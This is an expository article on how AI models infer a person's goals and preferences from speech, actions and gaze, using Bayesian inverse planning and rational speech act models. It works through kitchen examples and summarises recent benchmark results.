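# How Interactive Agents Infer a Person's Goals from Language, from Vision and from Both

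## Goals, evidence and channels

Goal inference means working out what a person is trying to achieve from what they say, do and look at. Household robots, phone assistants and smart glasses all need to do this because people seldom say everything they want. Cognitive scientists study how humans do it, using mostly the same mathematics as the engineers who build assistants.

A person in a kitchen fills a kettle, switches it on and asks for the milk. An assistant, such as a robot with a camera and a microphone, must decide how to help. It could only hand over the milk, or it could also fetch one or two mugs or point out that the carton is empty. The right choice depends on the person's goal, the state of the kitchen and what the person believes about that state, and the assistant may be unsure of all three.

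A person's *goal* is the outcome they are trying to bring about, which the assistant cannot observe and must infer. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) defines a goal as a set of end states. For example, the goal "a cup of milky tea is ready" covers thousands of arrangements of the kitchen, with the mug on the left or the right and the spoon in or out of the sink. The definition groups these arrangements because the person does not care which one comes about.

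The *state* is the actual condition of the world, including where the milk is, how much remains and where the person is standing. A camera shows only part of the state, leaving out things like the inside of a closed fridge.

People act on their *belief* about the state, which may be wrong. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) treats a belief as a probability distribution over possible states, made up of probabilities for each object's location. The person in the kitchen may be almost certain that there is milk in the fridge even though a housemate finished it that morning. The request is then good evidence of the person's goal but not of what is in the fridge, and an assistant that knows the carton is empty should not conclude that the person wants an empty carton.

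Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, showed that people readily allow for false beliefs when inferring what someone wants. In one of their animations, a student leaves his office looking for lunch and can see a Korean food truck nearby. He walks past it and round a building, finds a Lebanese truck on the far side, then turns back and goes to the Korean one. Sixteen viewers judged that he wanted Mexican food most and had expected to find the Mexican truck round the corner. No Mexican truck appears in the scene, so a method that chooses only among the objects in view could not give this answer. People can also use someone's actions to infer facts about the surroundings. Baker and colleagues point out that if the student had gone round the building and stayed there, an observer who couldn't see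 the far side could have concluded that a truck stood there and that he preferred it to the Korean one.

An observer that has seen more than the person must keep its own evidence separate from the person's. Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) study theory of mind, the ability to attribute goals, beliefs and other mental states to others. In *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?*, they call it "perspective leakage" when events that the person had no access to affect the observer's conclusions about that person's mind. A robot that saw the housemate drink the last of the milk makes this error if it assumes that the person knows the milk is gone.

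A *channel* is one kind of evidence about the person or the surroundings, such as speech, written text, video or gaze. In the kitchen, the assistant receives the request as speech and the filling of the kettle as video. People also give evidence without meaning to. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of shoes lined up by a front door. Somebody made the effort to line them up, so their position is evidence of what the household wants.

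### Bayes' rule for goals

Bayes' rule turns evidence into probabilities for the possible goals:

$$P(g \mid o, s) \propto P(o \mid g, s)\,P(g)$$

Here $g$ is one candidate goal, $o$ is what the assistant has observed the person do or say, and $s$ is the state of the surroundings. $P(g)$ is the *prior*, the probability of the goal before the observation. $P(o \mid g, s)$ is the *likelihood*, the probability that a person with goal $g$ in state $s$ would act or speak this way. $P(g \mid o, s)$ is the *posterior*, the probability of the goal after the observation. The sign $\propto$ means "is proportional to". The assistant computes the product on the right for every candidate goal, then divides each product by the sum of them all so that the posteriors add up to 1.

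The likelihood is the probability of a behaviour given a goal. This direction is easier to model because planning software already computes what a sensible agent would do to reach a given goal. Researchers call the reverse step, inferring the goal from behaviour, inverse planning. The rule can only divide probability among the goals on its list, so if the list contains only tea and coffee, the assistant cannot infer that the goal is the hot-water bottle, whatever the evidence.

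The likelihood includes the state $s$ because the same action can serve different goals depending on the state. Filling a kettle suggests tea if there is a teapot beside it, but dinner if there is a pan and a packet of pasta. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) mentions a head chef who sends a cook for two raw eggs, which are a step towards either a frittata or a soufflé. An observer can't tell from the eggs alone which dish the chef wants, but might be able to tell from the rest of the kitchen.

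In a cleaner demonstration from the same paper, sixteen people watched a dot move through a simple maze towards one of three marked goals, and rated the goals whenever the animation paused. The dot went round a wall that stood in its way. When the wall was solid, viewers gave similar probabilities to the goals in the upper and lower right corners, since the way round was essentially the shortest route to both. In another version, the wall had a gap in the middle and the dot followed the same path. Viewers now rated the lower goal much less likely while the dot was still going round, because a dot heading there would have taken the short cut through the gap. Only the gap differed between the two versions, so a model given the path without the wall could not have reproduced the viewers' judgements.

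Strictly, the prior should also depend on the surroundings. Baker and colleagues write it as the probability of the goal given the environment, which limits the list to goals a person could achieve there. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) also makes a goal's prior inversely proportional to the length of the shortest plan for reaching it, so a goal whose shortest plan is twice as long starts out half as likely. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give every goal the same prior. The plain $P(g)$ is a fair approximation when all the goals are about equally easy to reach, but a bad one when they aren't, as in a kitchen with tea but no coffee.

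When the person may be mistaken, the likelihood also has to depend on their belief, because people act on what they believe. Somebody who walks past the fridge and opens a cupboard may not want milk, or may want it and think it is in the cupboard. *MMToM-QA* (2024), a set of test questions about people's goals and beliefs, therefore comes with a method that scores each goal together with a belief. *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2024) adds the state as a third unknown, for observers who see only part of the scene themselves. The number of combinations grows rapidly with each added unknown. This second method lists the possible beliefs by distributing a fixed number of equal portions of probability over the possible states. Even in a world far simpler than a kitchen, with only four states, three portions give 20 possible beliefs. If there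 are also four goals, the observer has to weigh 4 × 20 × 4 = 320 combinations of goal, belief and state.

### Choosing well, but not perfectly

The likelihood requires a model of how people choose. Suppose the assistant assumed that people always take the best available action. Someone who opened the wrong cupboard while looking for a mug would then have a probability of zero of wanting a mug, and nothing that happened afterwards could raise it again. The usual remedy is to assume that people are *Boltzmann-rational*: they choose better options with exponentially higher probability, but do not always choose the best one. For an action $a$,

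$$P(a \mid g, s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, U_g(a, s))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, U_g(a', s))}$$

$U_g(a, s)$ measures how good action $a$ is in state $s$ for someone with goal $g$. In a maze, it could be minus the length of the remaining path. The denominator sums over every action $a'$ available to the person, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

The number $\beta$ is the rationality parameter. If one of two actions is better by one unit, a person with $\beta = 0$ picks between them at random. The person picks the better one about 73% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and about 95% at $\beta = 3$, and the chance of picking it approaches 100% as $\beta$ grows.

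With a high $\beta$, a small detour is strong evidence against a goal, while with a low $\beta$ the observer treats the detour as noise and needs many more actions to reach a firm view. Baker and colleagues found a corresponding trade-off in their mazes, where high values fit direct paths very well and wandering ones very badly, while low values fit most paths moderately well. An assistant does not have to fix $\beta$ in advance. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues put a prior on it so that their system can estimate how carefully the person plans as well as what the person wants.

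The formula also covers words. Jeon and colleagues treat speaking as choosing one utterance from those available, and the robot can score each utterance by the behaviour it would lead to. Pushing a robot's arm aside or switching the robot off can be treated as a choice in the same way, so one calculation can combine evidence from very different channels. They acknowledge that the observer often has to guess what the options were. For example, a request for milk is evidence about a person's feelings towards oat milk only if the person knew oat milk was available.

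Boltzmann noise is also a crude model of human error. Given the state, a slip at one step doesn't change the chance of a slip at the next, whereas real mistakes often come in runs. For example, someone who forgets that the tea has run out may carry out several sensible steps of a plan that cannot succeed. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) built a model that represents mistaken goals, limited planning and slips of execution separately. They expected it to explain mistaken goals and plans better than the Boltzmann model.

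### Measuring uncertainty in bits

*Entropy* puts a single number on how unsure the assistant is:

$$H = -\sum_{g} P(g)\,\log_2 P(g)$$

Entropy is measured in bits. For four equally likely goals, $H = 4 \times \tfrac{1}{4} \times \log_2 4 = 2$ bits, and for a goal that is certain, $H = 0$. *Information gain* is the entropy before an observation minus the entropy after it. If an observation rules out two of the four goals and leaves the other two equally likely, entropy falls from 2 bits to 1 bit, so the information gain is 1 bit.

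A single observation can have a negative gain. For example, an assistant that was almost sure the person wanted tea becomes less sure when the person takes out a hot-water bottle, although the correction is useful. The average gain over everything the assistant might observe, weighted by the probability of each observation, cannot be negative. An assistant can use this average to decide what evidence to seek. Jeon and colleagues had a simulated robot use it to choose what kind of feedback to request. In the settings they tried, demonstrations were the best choice while the robot had little information, and comparisons between two options were better later.

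### What the models take in and put out

A *language model* is a neural network that takes in text and puts out text by assigning a probability to each possible next piece of text. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use these probabilities to estimate how probable a person's sentence would be if the person had a certain plan in mind. This estimate is the likelihood for words. A *vision-language model* (VLM) takes in images or video together with text, and also puts out text.

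A language model therefore needs a person or another program to describe the kitchen in words first. *Inferring the Unspoken* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025, since revised to cover models from 2026) tested both visual and text-only input in simulated homes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a VLM, received one video frame per second, interleaved with text. GPT-5.5, which can also accept images, received only text, consisting of a log of the actions and a scene graph (a structured list of the objects and how they relate to one another). The video input misses whatever happens between frames, while the log is unrealistic because it records the actions perfectly, which no real camera does.

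Many researchers ask a model for the person's goal directly instead of calculating it explicitly from a prior and a likelihood. In *Video-Only ToM* (2026), the model receives egocentric video, recorded from the person's own viewpoint, and answers a question such as "What is C's future goal?" The answer may be right, but it comes without a posterior over the alternatives unless the researchers find a way to extract one.

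### Goals, instructions and preferences

Following an instruction means turning words into an action, such as passing the milk when a person asks for it. Inferring the goal means working out what the person wants the milk for. The two tasks differ whenever the instruction leaves something unspecified, as in a household problem from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues. A person puts three plates on the table and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" The person doesn't say how many, but the assistant can infer from the plates that the goal is a table set for three, which requires three of each.

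Baker and colleagues (2009) distinguish general preferences, which apply across situations, from goals, which arise afresh in each one. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, illustrate the difference with a traveller who says "I'd like the JetBlue flight". A system that only follows instructions books that flight. A system that learns preferences also leans towards JetBlue next time, because the traveller said "JetBlue" rather than "the expensive flight" when both descriptions fit. It should remain unsure about price, since the traveller may still like cheap flights, other things being equal.

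Current models handle stated instructions far better than unstated preferences. Xu and colleagues showed each model three demonstrations of a simulated person's habits, then gave it a vague instruction in a new scene. Every language model they tested met the literal instruction more than 95% of the time. GPT-5.5 named the relevant preference correctly in 85% of cases when it read exact logs of the demonstrations, but in only 50% when it had no demonstrations. Gemini 3.1 Pro, working from video, was correct in 58%. Acting on a known preference was much easier than inferring one. On tasks about where things go and how to handle them, a correct plan had about 16 steps. Gemini's plans were on average 8.7 edits away from the correct one when it had to infer the preference from the demonstrations, and 0.2 edits away when the researchers told it the preference. The homes were simulated and the researchers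 wrote the preferences, so the percentages may not carry over to real households, but the gap between being told a preference and having to infer it is too large for those limitations to explain.

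## What words alone reveal about a goal

An assistant with no camera can still learn a good deal about a person's goal from a request, depending on how it interprets the words. A *literal listener* accepts any action that fits their meaning. A *pragmatic listener* infers which goal would have led the person to choose those words over the alternatives, which linguists call pragmatic inference.

Suppose the assistant has a written list of the items on the counter: a blue mug, a blue bowl and a green mug. The person says, "Pass me the blue one." A literal listener would consider the blue mug and the blue bowl equally likely, but a pragmatic listener would favor the mug, because a person who wanted the bowl could have simply said "the bowl."

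### The rational speech act equations

The rational speech act framework, which Frank and Goodman introduced in 2012, expresses that reason in three equations. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, write them for a listener who is inferring the state of the world. For a listener inferring a goal $g$ from an utterance $u$, they become:

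$$L_0(g \mid u) \propto [\![u]\!](g)$$

$$S_1(u \mid g) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\,[\log L_0(g \mid u) - C(u)]\big)$$

$$L_1(g \mid u) \propto S_1(u \mid g)\,P(g)$$

$L_0$ is the literal listener. The term $[\![u]\!](g)$ is 1 if the words $u$ are true of the goal $g$ and 0 otherwise, so $L_0$ discards the goals that don't fit and treats the rest as equally likely. $S_1$ is a speaker who prefers words that would lead $L_0$ to the right goal, with a penalty $C(u)$ for words that take more effort. This speaker is Boltzmann-rational, and $\alpha$ plays the same role for words as $\beta$ does for actions. $L_1$ is the pragmatic listener, who applies Bayes' rule with $S_1$ as the likelihood.

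To apply the equations to the request, assume that the person chooses among four descriptions of equal cost ("blue", "green", "mug" and "bowl"), that $\alpha = 1$, and that the three objects are equally likely beforehand. Someone who wants the blue bowl can say "bowl", which identifies it for certain, or "blue", which gives the literal listener a 50% chance of choosing correctly. They therefore say "bowl" two-thirds of the time and "blue" one-third. For someone who wants the blue mug, "mug" and "blue" each fit two objects, so they say each word half the time. On hearing "blue", the pragmatic listener compares 1/2 with 1/3 and gives the mug a probability of 0.6 and the bowl 0.4. Scontras and colleagues get the same numbers with coloured shapes.

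With a more careful speaker ($\alpha = 4$), the mug's probability rises to 0.89. The prior can also reverse the inference. If an open box of cereal makes the bowl three times as likely as the mug before the person speaks, the bowl's final probability at $\alpha = 1$ is 0.67, even though the person could have said "bowl".

The calculation also depends on what the person has noticed. If they haven't seen the green mug, they think "mug" would identify the blue one, so they have no more reason to say "blue" for the mug than for the bowl. The pragmatic listener is then back to 50–50 between the blue mug and the bowl. An assistant that reasons about word choice must therefore estimate the person's beliefs, just as one that reasons about actions must.

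Figurative speech is a harder problem. *(RSA)^2* (2025) proves that the standard equations give zero probability to any reading that conflicts with the literal meaning. A listener following them could never work out that "I've been waiting a hundred years for this tea" means a few minutes. To fix this, the paper models a listener who also considers which rhetorical strategy the speaker may be using.

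### Learning what someone values from feedback

A sentence can serve several purposes at once. Someone who says "This tea is too weak" is describing the tea, criticising whoever made it and asking for a stronger cup. The remark also suggests that they like strong tea in general. An assistant that recognises only the request will make this cup stronger but make the next one as weak as the first.

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, built a learner that handles different kinds of feedback with one calculation. It splits each utterance into a *sentiment*, a number for how positive the words are, and the *features* that the words are about. If the person says "Good job", the features are those of whatever the learner has just done. If the person says "You should have gone to the living room", they are those of the recommended action. "I don't like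 seeing you in the kitchen" names its features directly. The learner then fits a regression:

$$\zeta = f \cdot w + \text{noise}$$

Here $\zeta$ is the sentiment, $f$ lists the features and $w$ holds the unknown value that the person places on each feature. In the experiment, the learner started with an estimate of 0 and a variance of 25 for every feature, and the noise variance was 0.5. One teacher wrote that the light-blue squares were "high valued", which scored +13 for sentiment. That message alone raises the estimate for blue squares from 0 to about 12.7. Praise such as "Good job" is less specific. If the learner has just collected a blue square and a pink circle, it raises both estimates without showing which of the two the teacher values.

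Sumers and colleagues ran a game with 104 pairs of people. One player, the learner, steered a robot for eight seconds per level, collecting coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points. The other, the teacher, could see the values and sent free-form chat messages afterwards. Over ten levels, 63% of episodes contained evaluations, 34% descriptions and only 6% commands about what the learner should have done, so a system that could interpret only commands would have missed nearly all of the feedback. Teachers mostly described the shapes at first and switched to praise as their partner improved.

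Sumers and colleagues then compared three artificial learners. The literal learner used the regression unchanged. The pragmatic learner added two hand-written rules, which treated a bare mention such as "pink circles" as praise and lowered the value of features the teacher didn't mention. These rules don't use the recursive equations but rest on the same idea, that a teacher would have mentioned anything else that mattered. The third learner was a small neural network trained on the human games to predict values directly from the words and the robot's behaviour.

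In a live test, 148 new people each taught one of the three models. As a percentage of the highest possible score, the literal learner averaged 34.7, the network 35.0 and the pragmatic learner 42.8. Human learners had averaged 44.3, but it helped them somewhat that they could see their own scores, which the models could not. The pragmatic learner led the literal one by 7.8 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 12.9). The game was very simple, and lists of synonyms for a few colours and shapes were enough to find the features. But the literal and pragmatic learners used the same sentiment scores and word lists, so the gain came entirely from assumptions about how people talk.

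### Requests as evidence of preferences

Feedback is about something that has already happened. Lin and colleagues studied requests, using the flight-booking setting in which "I'd like the JetBlue flight" reveals a taste as well as a choice. They model a speaker who has two aims:

$$P(u \mid \theta, M) = \lambda\,P_{\text{action}}(u \mid \theta, M) + (1-\lambda)\,P_{\text{reward}}(u \mid \theta)$$

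$\theta$ represents the person's preferences and $M$ is the set of flights on offer. $P_{\text{action}}$ is the probability of the words if the person only wants to get the right flight today. $P_{\text{reward}}$ is the probability of the words if the person is describing what they like in general. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the instruction-following approach, in which the system works out which flight the words refer to and then infers preferences from that flight alone.

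The data came from 813 games between pairs of online workers, with 2,568 utterances. One player received preferences over eight flight features, such as carrier and price, and had to get a partner to book the best of three flights in each round. Lin and colleagues measured how often the preferences inferred by each model led to the right flight in 1,000 new sets of three. Guessing would be right a third of the time. The action-only model reached 52.8%, the model that treated words only as descriptions of preferences reached 57.8%, and the combined model reached 59.1%. Knowing three of the eight preferences exactly and nothing about the rest would give 60.2%.

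Most of the improvement therefore came from treating the words as evidence of preferences, and adding the chosen flight contributed little. Descriptions helped most in the early rounds of a game. People kept mentioning the same few strong preferences, while each new choice of flight gave some information about all eight features, so the choices became relatively more useful as the game went on. The test used the 91 highest-scoring games, so the figures describe people who communicated unusually well.

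One sentence may not be enough to tell the two readings apart. Someone who asks for "the cheap JetBlue flight" may like JetBlue, or may just be pointing to JetBlue's only cheap flight. When Lin and colleagues let the system use whichever reading worked better in each round, accuracy rose to 62.9%. A real assistant couldn't do this, because it requires knowing the right answer, but the result shows how much accuracy could improve if the system guessed the speaker's purpose better.

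### Using a language model as the listener

These systems had small vocabularies, but a language model can estimate $P(u \mid g)$ for almost any sentence. The assistant prompts the model with a description of the situation and one candidate goal, then reads off the probability that the model assigns to each successive word the person said. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole sentence. The assistant repeats this for every candidate goal and applies Bayes' rule.

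Suppose the model gives "It's freezing in here" a probability of 1 in 10,000 if the person wants the window shut and 1 in 40,000 if they want a hot drink. Both probabilities are tiny, but only their ratio matters. If the two goals were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the person wants the window shut is now 0.8. The estimate reflects how people in general talk, so it can be wrong for someone who speaks unusually.

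The speaker equation is harder to compute, because its denominator covers everything the person might have said. Lin and colleagues approximated it with a fixed set of short utterances from their training data. *Where and What* (2026), which describes a system that recommends items during a conversation, also treats the exact calculation as intractable. For each item, it compares only two hypotheses, that the user likes the item and that the user dislikes it.

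Listing the candidate goals is a separate problem, since people in an open conversation can want anything. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, have a language model write the list. After each exchange, the model proposes new goals in plain English and removes unlikely ones. A shopper's goal might start as "buy cake ingredients", become "vanilla cake for 12" and then gain "no dairy". To rank the list, the system prompts the model to judge which of two goals is more likely, repeats this for other pairs and tallies the wins and losses.

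Ma and colleagues tested the ranking step on 30 multiple-choice questions. When the right answer was among 20 candidates, pairwise ranking picked it every time, while asking the model directly for the most likely candidate or for a set of probabilities succeeded 56% to 63% of the time. When the model had to write the candidates itself, the accuracy of pairwise ranking fell to 33%, about the same as every other method. The test was small and didn't use conversations, but the size of the drop suggests that thinking of the right goal can be harder than recognising it.

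### How well recent models infer unstated goals

In Xu and colleagues' simulated homes, models handled stated instructions better than unstated preferences, and a similar gap appears in text conversations. *Can large language models interpret unstructured chat data on dynamic group decision-making* (2026) compared GPT-4o and GPT-5 with human annotators on group chats about choosing a restaurant. It reports F1 scores, where 1 means that a model's answers match the annotators' exactly. GPT-5 scored 1.00 for listing the restaurants and 0.38 for interpreting unstated intentions, while GPT-4o scored 0.91 and 0.37.

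Indirect wording explains part of the difficulty. In *UserBench*, a travel-planning test by Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), simulated users never state a preference outright. A user who wants direct flights says that their schedule is packed tight. The best of eleven models, all from 2025 or earlier, was GPT-4o, which chose a suitable option for 36% of the flights, hotels and other items when it could name only one of each. When it could name several and only the best one counted, the figure was 73%. It had often narrowed the options down without knowing which one the user would want. Some failures had other causes, since the test also corrupted some of the search results.

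In the tests of *AURA* (2026), agents gained more from looking past the literal question than from a separate step for inferring intent. The tests use 100 queries whose wording hides what the person needs. An agent that answered only the literal question covered 22% of the hidden needs. An ordinary agent without the separate step covered 73%, and adding that step raised the figure to 80%. A small model, GPT-4o-mini, served as both agent and judge, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the percentages.

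Success also falls as the number of hidden goals grows. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025), four small models questioned simulated users who had up to three hidden preferences. An answer counted as a success only if it met all of a user's preferences. Success rates ranged from 32% to 98%, depending on the task, the topic and the number of preferences.

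Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, removed some of a person's goals from formal planning problems and showed models the plan the person expected. On problems about planetary rovers, Qwen3.5-27B found 75% of the missing goals but produced a complete and correct list in only 52% of cases. That was the best result in their main comparison, and the worst was 1%. The inputs were symbolic descriptions rather than conversation, which may be easier or harder for a language model to read. None of the models asked a question without being told to.

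Nearly all of these studies rely on simulated users or invented problems, and several used models that stronger ones have since replaced, so they don't give a reliable success rate for today's best assistants.

### What people say easily and what they leave out

Some goals are far easier to state than to show through actions. One of Lin's players wrote "Anything but American", which rules out an airline immediately, whereas an observer might watch many bookings before deciding that its absence wasn't chance. Another player stated a conditional goal, preferring Delta "if affordable". "Vanilla cake for 12" describes a party that hasn't happened yet, and "I want to eat more healthily" covers thousands of meals without specifying any. A system still has to interpret such sentences correctly. The neural network in Sumers and colleagues' study misinterpreted descriptions of what the teacher disliked,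 because its training data contained few such descriptions.

People leave out whatever they expect the listener to fill in. They say "that one" or "the same again", and the assistant has to work out what they mean. *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (2026) builds test conversations around three kinds of incomplete message: one that gives only part of the information, one that uses a pronoun for something mentioned earlier, and one that depends on a detail from many turns before. In all three, the missing information is somewhere in the text. The text may not contain it when the person is pointing at something, or when they ask for "the forks" and the number depends on the plates on the table.

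People also leave out context that seems obvious to them but that the assistant may not know. Sikes and Sreedharan describe someone who asks a banking chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot instead pays immediately from the current account, which triggers overdraft fees. It followed the literal request, but the person had a second goal that they thought they didn't need to state.

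People also can't mention what they don't know. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, give the example of a new hiker buying boots who has never heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread on the sole. The hiker would care about it because it affects which ground the boots are safe on, but listening can't reveal a preference the hiker hasn't formed. *AcCoRD* (2026) includes such preferences in its tests of assistants. Direct questions can't bring them out, so the assistant has to present the relevant facts first.

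### When people misreport what they want

People sometimes make unreliable statements about what they want because they are being polite, exaggerating, or answering a question they have never thought about. One could therefore argue that an assistant should give such statements little weight.

Politeness is the easiest of these to handle, because a pragmatic listener can treat a statement as evidence without believing it. Suppose a guest would call the tea "lovely" 90% of the time if they liked it and 60% of the time if they didn't. If the two were equally likely beforehand, the compliment raises the probability that they liked it only from 50% to 60%. Scontras and colleagues describe extensions of the framework in which the speaker has motives other than conveying information. These extensions work only if the listener has a fair idea of those motives. An assistant that misjudges them may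 ignore sincere praise or take empty praise seriously.

People who seem to misreport a preference sometimes haven't formed one yet. Saracay and colleagues asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater they were imagining buying, and let them request examples or an explanation instead of answering. Nobody answered all ten questions directly. When people asked for examples, they could then state a preference 85% of the time, and when they asked for an explanation, they could do so 75% of the time. An assistant that pressed for an immediate answer might have recorded a guess as a real preference.

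Performance can drop sharply when users form their preferences gradually. Saracay and colleagues built a shopping test around simulated users who do this. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it received every preference at the start. That figure fell to 27.6% when it had to learn the preferences through conversation and the user then chose from its recommendations. No model got users to reveal more than 54% of their preferences. Searching was evidently not the main problem, and neither was dishonesty, since these users never lied.

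The objection is strongest for people who are sincerely wrong about their own goals. The experiments by Sumers and Lin can't address it, because they assigned preferences to participants, who therefore knew their goals and had every reason to state them. Someone who says they want to cut down on sugar and then stirs two spoonfuls into their tea may be mistaken about their goal or may be failing to live up to it. An assistant that has only the statement doesn't see the sugar, so it has no reason to consider either possibility.

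## What watching a person reveals, and how showing compares with telling

An assistant with a camera would see the two spoonfuls of sugar but would still have to work out what they mean. The person may care less about sugar than they said, or may be making the tea for someone else. Inverse planning is the main method for turning such observations into probabilities. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) described it for characters moving around a simple animated world.

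### Inverse planning step by step

The observer lists the candidate goals, works out how a sensible person would pursue each one, scores how well the observed actions fit each plan, and updates the probability of each goal with Bayes' rule.

Suppose someone walks into a kitchen and an observer considers two possible goals, the kettle and the fridge. The kettle is four steps ahead, and the fridge is two steps ahead and three to the right. To keep the arithmetic short, the observer compares only two moves at each point, forwards and to the right, and sets β to 1.

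If a person wants the kettle, a first step forwards would leave them 3 steps away from it and a step to the right would leave them 5 away, so the Boltzmann formula gives "forwards" a probability of 0.88. If they want the fridge, either move would leave them 4 steps away, so each has a probability of 0.5. The person steps forwards. If the goals were equally likely at the start, the kettle's probability is now 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.5) = 0.64, and a second step forwards raises it to 0.76. Both steps also lie on a shortest route to the fridge, but someone going there would have been equally likely to turn right each time.

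The person then turns right. That move has a probability of 0.12 if the goal is the kettle and 0.88 if it is the fridge, so the probability that the goal is the kettle falls to 0.30. Another step to the right lowers it to 0.05.

In the 2009 maze experiments by Baker and colleagues, the planner could move the dot in eight directions or leave it still. Moving straight or standing still carried a penalty of 1, and moving diagonally carried a penalty of √2. The same calculation can predict what the person will do next. The observer predicts the next move under each possible goal, then averages the predictions, weighting each by the current probability of that goal.

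### Looking in the wrong cupboard

The kettle example assumes that the person knows where everything is. Suppose instead that the person may not know that the left cupboard holds plates and the right one holds mugs. The person opens the left cupboard, looks inside and closes it without taking anything. The observer now needs to consider combinations of what the person wants and where they believe things are.

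Assume that the person is equally likely to want a plate or a mug, and that there is a 20% chance that they have the two cupboards mixed up. They open the cupboard where they expect to find what they want 90% of the time. On seeing the plates, someone who wants a plate leaves without one only 5% of the time, and someone who wants a mug does so 95% of the time. Bayes' rule then gives these probabilities:

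| Goal | Belief about the cupboards | Before | After opening the left one | After closing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plate | Correct | 40% | 72% | 13% |
| Mug | Correct | 40% | 8% | 27% |
| Plate | Mixed up | 10% | 2% | under 1% |
| Mug | Mixed up | 10% | 18% | 60% |

The failed search has raised the probability that the person wants a mug from 50% to 87%, and the probability that they had the cupboards mixed up from 20% to 61%. An observer that assumed the person knew the kitchen would have to treat opening the wrong door as a slip. It would put the probability that they want a mug at only 68%, and it would have no reason to tell them where the mugs are.

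Context can change which pair of goal and belief is more likely. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) describes a student who walks to the library on a Sunday and finds it locked. He probably wanted a book and thought the library was open. But if he is carrying a book that is due back tomorrow, he may have known the library was closed and come to use the night drop box.

The same paper used the food-truck scenes to test whether an observer needs to model beliefs. Sixteen people rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had expected to find in the parking space that he couldn't see at first. The full model's predictions correlated with these ratings at 0.90 for desires and 0.76 for beliefs. A version in which the student knew where every truck was reached only 0.67 for desires and 0.11 for beliefs. These figures exclude 24 of the 78 scenes because they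 stopped partway along the path and many participants seemed to find them confusing. Since the student is animated and has no real desires, the correlations measure only how closely the model matches people's judgements.

Beliefs were harder to infer than desires, and Baker and colleagues suggest this is because people's actions reveal their beliefs less directly. When a thirsty person reaches for a glass on the table, the goal is fairly plain, but no movement shows so directly what the person thinks is in the glass.

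### Why the same actions fit several goals

Someone making tea and someone filling a hot-water bottle both boil the kettle first. If a step is equally probable under two goals, Bayes' rule leaves their relative probabilities unchanged, so an observer can watch all the shared steps and learn nothing about which of the two goals the person has.

Odd behaviour has the opposite problem, because too many explanations fit it. In the 2009 paper, Baker and colleagues describe a woman who walks down a street, stops, turns and runs the other way. She may be moving erratically towards a single goal, she may have changed her mind, or she may have just finished an errand such as posting a letter. The researchers modelled each explanation and compared all three models with people's ratings of 99 maze animations. The model that allowed changes of goal correlated best with the ratings, at 0.97, followed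 by the errand model at 0.93 and the model with one fixed goal and some noise at 0.82.

A much cruder rule, which used only the latest move and guessed whichever goal the dot had just moved towards, reached 0.96, so the full calculation added little on most paths. The rule failed where the latest move fitted two goals but the earlier path favoured one of them. For example, when the dot had passed the gap in the wall without going through it, viewers rated the upper corner nearly twice as likely as the lower one, while the rule scored the two about equally.

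A second experiment showed sixteen people the path and then asked what the goal had been at some earlier moment. The model that allowed changes of goal correlated with their answers at 0.95 and the crude rule at 0.91, but the two models that couldn't change their answer along the way correlated at only 0.57 and 0.58. An assistant that never discounts old evidence will therefore misjudge people who change their minds. How quickly it should do so is unclear, because the best-fitting chance of a change of goal after each move was 0.25 when people judged as they watched and 0.65 when they judged afterwards.

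Habits are harder to fit into inverse planning. Baker and colleagues base it on decisions people make by looking ahead with a model of the world, and they acknowledge evidence that the brain also has a system that works without one. Someone who takes out two mugs every morning may do so out of habit on a day when their housemate is away, and an inverse planner would infer that a second person wants tea. A record of earlier mornings could correct this inference, but only if the observer treats habit as a possible explanation.

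Behaviour leaves some things about a person undetermined, even if the person is perfectly consistent. In the Boltzmann formula, β and the utilities appear only as a product, so doubling every utility and halving β gives exactly the same probabilities. Behaviour alone therefore can't distinguish a person with strong preferences who chooses carelessly from one with weak preferences who chooses carefully. Object features cause a similar problem. A person who picks up a pink circle may value pink things, circles or only pink circles. Watching them pick up more pink circles doesn't help, but seeing them leave a pink triangle behind would.

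### Where a person looks and points

A person's gaze can reveal their goal before their actions do. Suppose 60% of people boiling a kettle for tea glance at the teapot, compared with 10% of those boiling it for a hot-water bottle. If the two goals are equally likely at first, seeing a glance raises the probability of tea from 50% to 86%. The 10% allows for people who are distracted or looking for something else.

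Gaze also gives evidence about beliefs, because people usually know about what they have seen. The animations in the food-truck experiment shaded the parts of the campus that were out of the student's sight, and the full model revised his beliefs as new areas came into view. Baker and colleagues also tested a version in which his beliefs stayed fixed whatever he saw. Its correlation with people's ratings fell from 0.90 to 0.61 for desires and from 0.76 to 0.39 for beliefs. The student could see in every direction at once, so the experiment measured the value of knowing his line of sight, not his eye movements. A camera that tracked a real person's eyes could also discount objects that were unobstructed but behind the person.

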